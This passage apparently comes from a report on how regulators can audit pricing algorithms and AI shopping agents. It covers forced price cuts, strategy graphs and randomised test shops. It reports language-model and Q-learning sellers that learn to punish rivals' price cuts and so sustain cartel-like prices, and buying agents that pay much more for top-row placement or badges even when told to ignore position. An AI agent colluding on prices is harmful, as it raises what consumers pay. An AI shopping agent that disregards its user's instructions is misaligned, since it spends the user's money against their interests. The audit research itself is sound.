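The audit passed most of its positive controls. Q-learning sellers like Calvano's responded to a price cut with one 1.3 times as large, and the original cut lost money. Language models that Tran and Yu had told to punish also did so, both as sellers and as traders in a simulated financial market. In that market, a few traders know what an asset is worth. The more they order, the more they move the price against themselves, so a cartel would keep its orders small.

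The exception was a group of traders told to punish whenever total orders in the previous round looked too large. That total included random orders from other participants, which often triggered punishment when nobody had deviated. Because the traders were often punishing anyway, a forced deviation had no clear effect and was profitable. The audit can therefore miss agents that try to punish deviations but can't tell them from noise.

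### The same objective, different rules

Tran and Yu also used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to teach a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices. One version trained against a rival that always copied the model's last price, and the other against a rival that charged the monopoly price in about half of the rounds and undercut it in the rest. Both versions learned from the same reward, their own profit, with each round counting 0.9 times as much as the one before.

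Tran and Yu then paired each version with an identical seller. Both pairs in the main comparison charged twice their cost in nearly every round and reached a profit index of 0.96. When one seller had to cut its price by 10 percent, the results were completely different.

| Trained against | Profit index | Rival's response to the cut | Gain or loss from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival that copied its price | 0.96 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
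| A rival that often undercut it | 0.96 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The last column covers nine rounds, in units of one round's competitive profit. The first version had learned to avoid provoking its rival but not to punish price cuts, because its training rival had never cut its price first. The second version had learned to match cuts, because copying a low price won customers when its training rival soon returned to the monopoly price. It could enforce a cartel with an identical seller even though nobody had trained it to do so.

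This enforcement was fragile. At a price of 2.00, each seller earns 0.333 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 1.80 earns 0.421 in that round, but if it then goes back to 2.00 while its rival charges 1.80, it earns only 0.237. The loss is barely larger than the gain, so whether the cut is profitable depends on what happens in later rounds. Tran and Yu repeated the training nine times with different random numbers. In four of the resulting pairs, both prices stayed low for long enough that the cut lost money. In three, the sellers took turns charging the low price, and the cut was profitable. The last two pairs often ended up charging no more than their costs even without a forced cut. Small cuts were profitable even in the pairs that enforced their high price, partly because 2.00 is above the monopoly price.

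The comparison also shows why a response rule is poor evidence of an objective. Two sellers with the same reward learned opposite reactions to a price cut. Different rewards also led to nearly the same rule when Tran and Yu trained the model only against itself. One version's reward included future profit and another's counted only the current round, but both versions charged about 0.50 above cost and barely responded to price cuts.

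The learned rules were also not the best ones for the sellers' objective. The rival that undercut a seller would have stopped for ten rounds if the seller had answered with a price war. Over a whole training episode, fighting these wars would have earned about 5 percent more than the best alternative. None of the nine sellers learned to fight them, because each tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities. An auditor who assumed that the sellers had found the best strategy would have to conclude that their objective was something other than long-run profit. When Tran and Yu forced a price war in one of every ten opportunities during training and let the model learn from the result, it started to choose price wars by itself, even though its objective had not changed.

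Q-learning agents in the financial market also produced an outcome that resembled collusion but had a different cause. Their trading was 86 percent of the way from the competitive level to the cartel's, but they didn't react when another trader deviated, and deviating was profitable. They traded less than the competitive level because they had stopped placing large orders after some turned out badly by chance. Agents that valued only the current round, and so had no reason to fear punishment, traded even less.

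Among nine language-model setups that set prices without special training, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cuts. It matched a 10 percent cut in full, but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Many of the others wrote about price wars without starting one. Tran and Yu also tested a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, with instructions to consider only the current round. Its prices still followed its rival's earlier prices, so this pattern, which Fish and colleagues had found consistent with punishment, is weaker evidence of punishment than it seemed.

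The audit requires copying the market and the agents in it, which a regulator could rarely do with a real market. It would instead have to rebuild the market in a test environment, or force price cuts in some of several similar markets and compare them with the rest. A rebuilt market would have to match the original closely. When Tran and Yu added one line with a low reference price to the prompt, 12 of 19 trained sellers charged that price almost all the time instead of the price they had learned. Forcing a cut also tests only the response to that cut, so sellers that punish only large or repeated cuts would pass a test with a single small one.

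### Reading the whole rule

A forced deviation shows the response to one situation. An auditor who can query a seller's program directly may be able to list its responses to every situation. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, consider programs that have finished learning and choose their prices from the last round's prices without randomness. Each pair of prices then leads to exactly one next pair. Drawing an arrow from each pair to the pair that follows it gives a strategy graph.

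The analysis starts with two sellers in Calvano's market who can each charge a low (competitive), medium or high (monopoly) price, which gives nine possible pairs of prices. For some discount factor, 101 combinations of the sellers' rules are Nash equilibria. From most starting points, prices settle at the low price in 28 of these combinations, the medium price in 48 and the high price in 25.

In the simplest competitive equilibrium, every pair of prices leads straight to both sellers charging the low price. A typical collusive equilibrium has two stages. After almost any deviation, both sellers charge the low price for a round as punishment, and then both return to the high price. Three features of the graph reflect this difference:

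- The largest bottleneck is the number of price pairs whose path to the final outcome passes through the same intermediate pair, counting that pair itself. It is 1 in the competitive example and 8 in the collusive one.
- The number of direct routes into the final outcome, including the arrow from that outcome to itself, is 9 in the competitive example and 2 in the collusive one.
- The average number of rounds needed to reach the final outcome is 0.89 in the competitive example and 1.67 in the collusive one.

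None of these features depends on costs, demand or even which prices are high. Eschenbaum and Meylahn checked how closely each one tracks the profit index in four settings. The table shows the correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

| Setting | Largest bottleneck | Direct routes | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 equilibria, three prices | 0.94 | −0.83 | 0.87 |
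| 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs, 15 prices | 0.67 | −0.67 | 0.57 |
| 600 pairs using another learning method, five prices | 0.66 | −0.41 | 0.55 |
| 500 trained pairs and 500 rematched pairs | 0.69 | −0.60 | 0.18 |

The rematched pairs combine programs that had learned against different rivals. They earned close to competitive profits, with an average index of 0.14 compared with 0.65 for the original pairs. The relationship between the graph and profits therefore isn't limited to one learning method. But all the tests used two sellers in the same kind of market, and individual results varied widely. Among Q-learning programs that gave the future very little weight, none of the features was closely related to profit.

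The measures miss more when sellers never forgive a deviation. In 27 of the 28 equilibria that Eschenbaum and Meylahn class as competitive, sellers who started at a certain higher price would keep charging it, because any deviation would lead to low prices forever. Most paths lead to the low price, so the measures describe only the part of the graph with those paths. However, Eschenbaum and Meylahn report that learning programs rarely produced graphs like this.

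The graph measures would also miss sellers that copy each other. If each of two sellers always charges the other's last price, a pair such as high and low becomes low and high, then high and low again. Equal prices never change. The nine price pairs therefore split into six separate groups with no bottleneck, even though the sellers match every price cut. The second version of Tran and Yu's seller often behaved much like this, so forcing a price cut could detect enforcement that the graph measures would miss.

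This audit requires less information from the companies than other audits do, because the auditor can query the programs without seeing their code or training data. The auditor must still confirm that these are the programs actually in use. The number of queries also grows quickly with the number of sellers and the length of their memory. With 15 prices, two sellers that remember one round require queries for 225 situations, while four sellers that remember two rounds require about 2.6 billion. Language models that choose at random and respond to written notes don't have a graph of this kind.

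Even a complete graph shows only the response rule. Changing the environment can reveal more. It revealed the delivery robot's objective because the robot made a new plan when its road closed. But once Calvano's programs stop learning, their tables of estimates are fixed, so a rise in costs would not change their prices, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that profit isn't their objective. To see how the objective affects their prices, the auditor would have to let the programs learn again under the new costs, and anyone with the code to do that could read the objective directly.

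### Randomised choices for buying agents

Software that shops for people is easier to test, because an auditor can present it with an invented shop. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built one for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) and asked language models to choose one of eight products on a page for a typical person. They made 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges in each version.

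Randomising lets an auditor separate these influences. In a real shop, popular products may have more reviews and also appear at the top of the page, so sales figures alone don't show which of these matters. Allouah and colleagues estimated the weights with a conditional logit model, which is the softmax model with each product's value calculated as a weighted sum of its features.

The weights are easiest to compare as price rises. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge added 1.06 to a product's value, and each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the price subtracted 1.62. The badge therefore offset an increase of 1.06/1.62, or 0.65, in the log price, which is a 92 percent price rise. The table shows the price rise that each advantage would offset.

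| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

All three models preferred cheaper products with better ratings and more reviews, as most shoppers would. They were less likely to choose a product marked as sponsored. But no shopper would knowingly pay twice as much for a product because it was in the top row. The statistical model of the agent's choices counts paying more for position as a preference like any other, because it can't separate what the agent values from how the agent makes mistakes.

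Changing the instructions gives some evidence about which weights reflect an agent's objective. When Allouah and colleagues told the agents to ignore position, it had largely the same effect as before. When the agents were also told to prioritize price, they became much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge, but position still mattered. If the agents were pursuing the goal in their instructions, their concern for price was part of that goal, but their attraction to the top row was not. This isn't proof, because a weight that doesn't respond to instructions could still reflect an objective from training.

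Another test used products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or better rated, so choosing a different one was very likely a mistake. When one product's rating was 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a different one 29 percent of the time. Such mistakes help an auditor estimate how noisy an agent is before interpreting its other choices.

This test needs much less access than the others. The auditor must be able to run the same model with the same instructions, but doesn't need market records or cooperation from other companies. The results describe how the agent weighs the features the auditor varied, on pages like those in the test, but other features can matter too. When Allouah and colleagues had a language model rewrite one product's description without inventing any features, the product's share of purchases rose by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points, depending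 on the buying agent.

The results also apply only to the version tested. A preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured products in the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top row and chose noticeably different products from the same selection. Repeating the test after each update would reveal such changes in the buying software, which an auditor who saw only sales might mistake for changes in customers' tastes.
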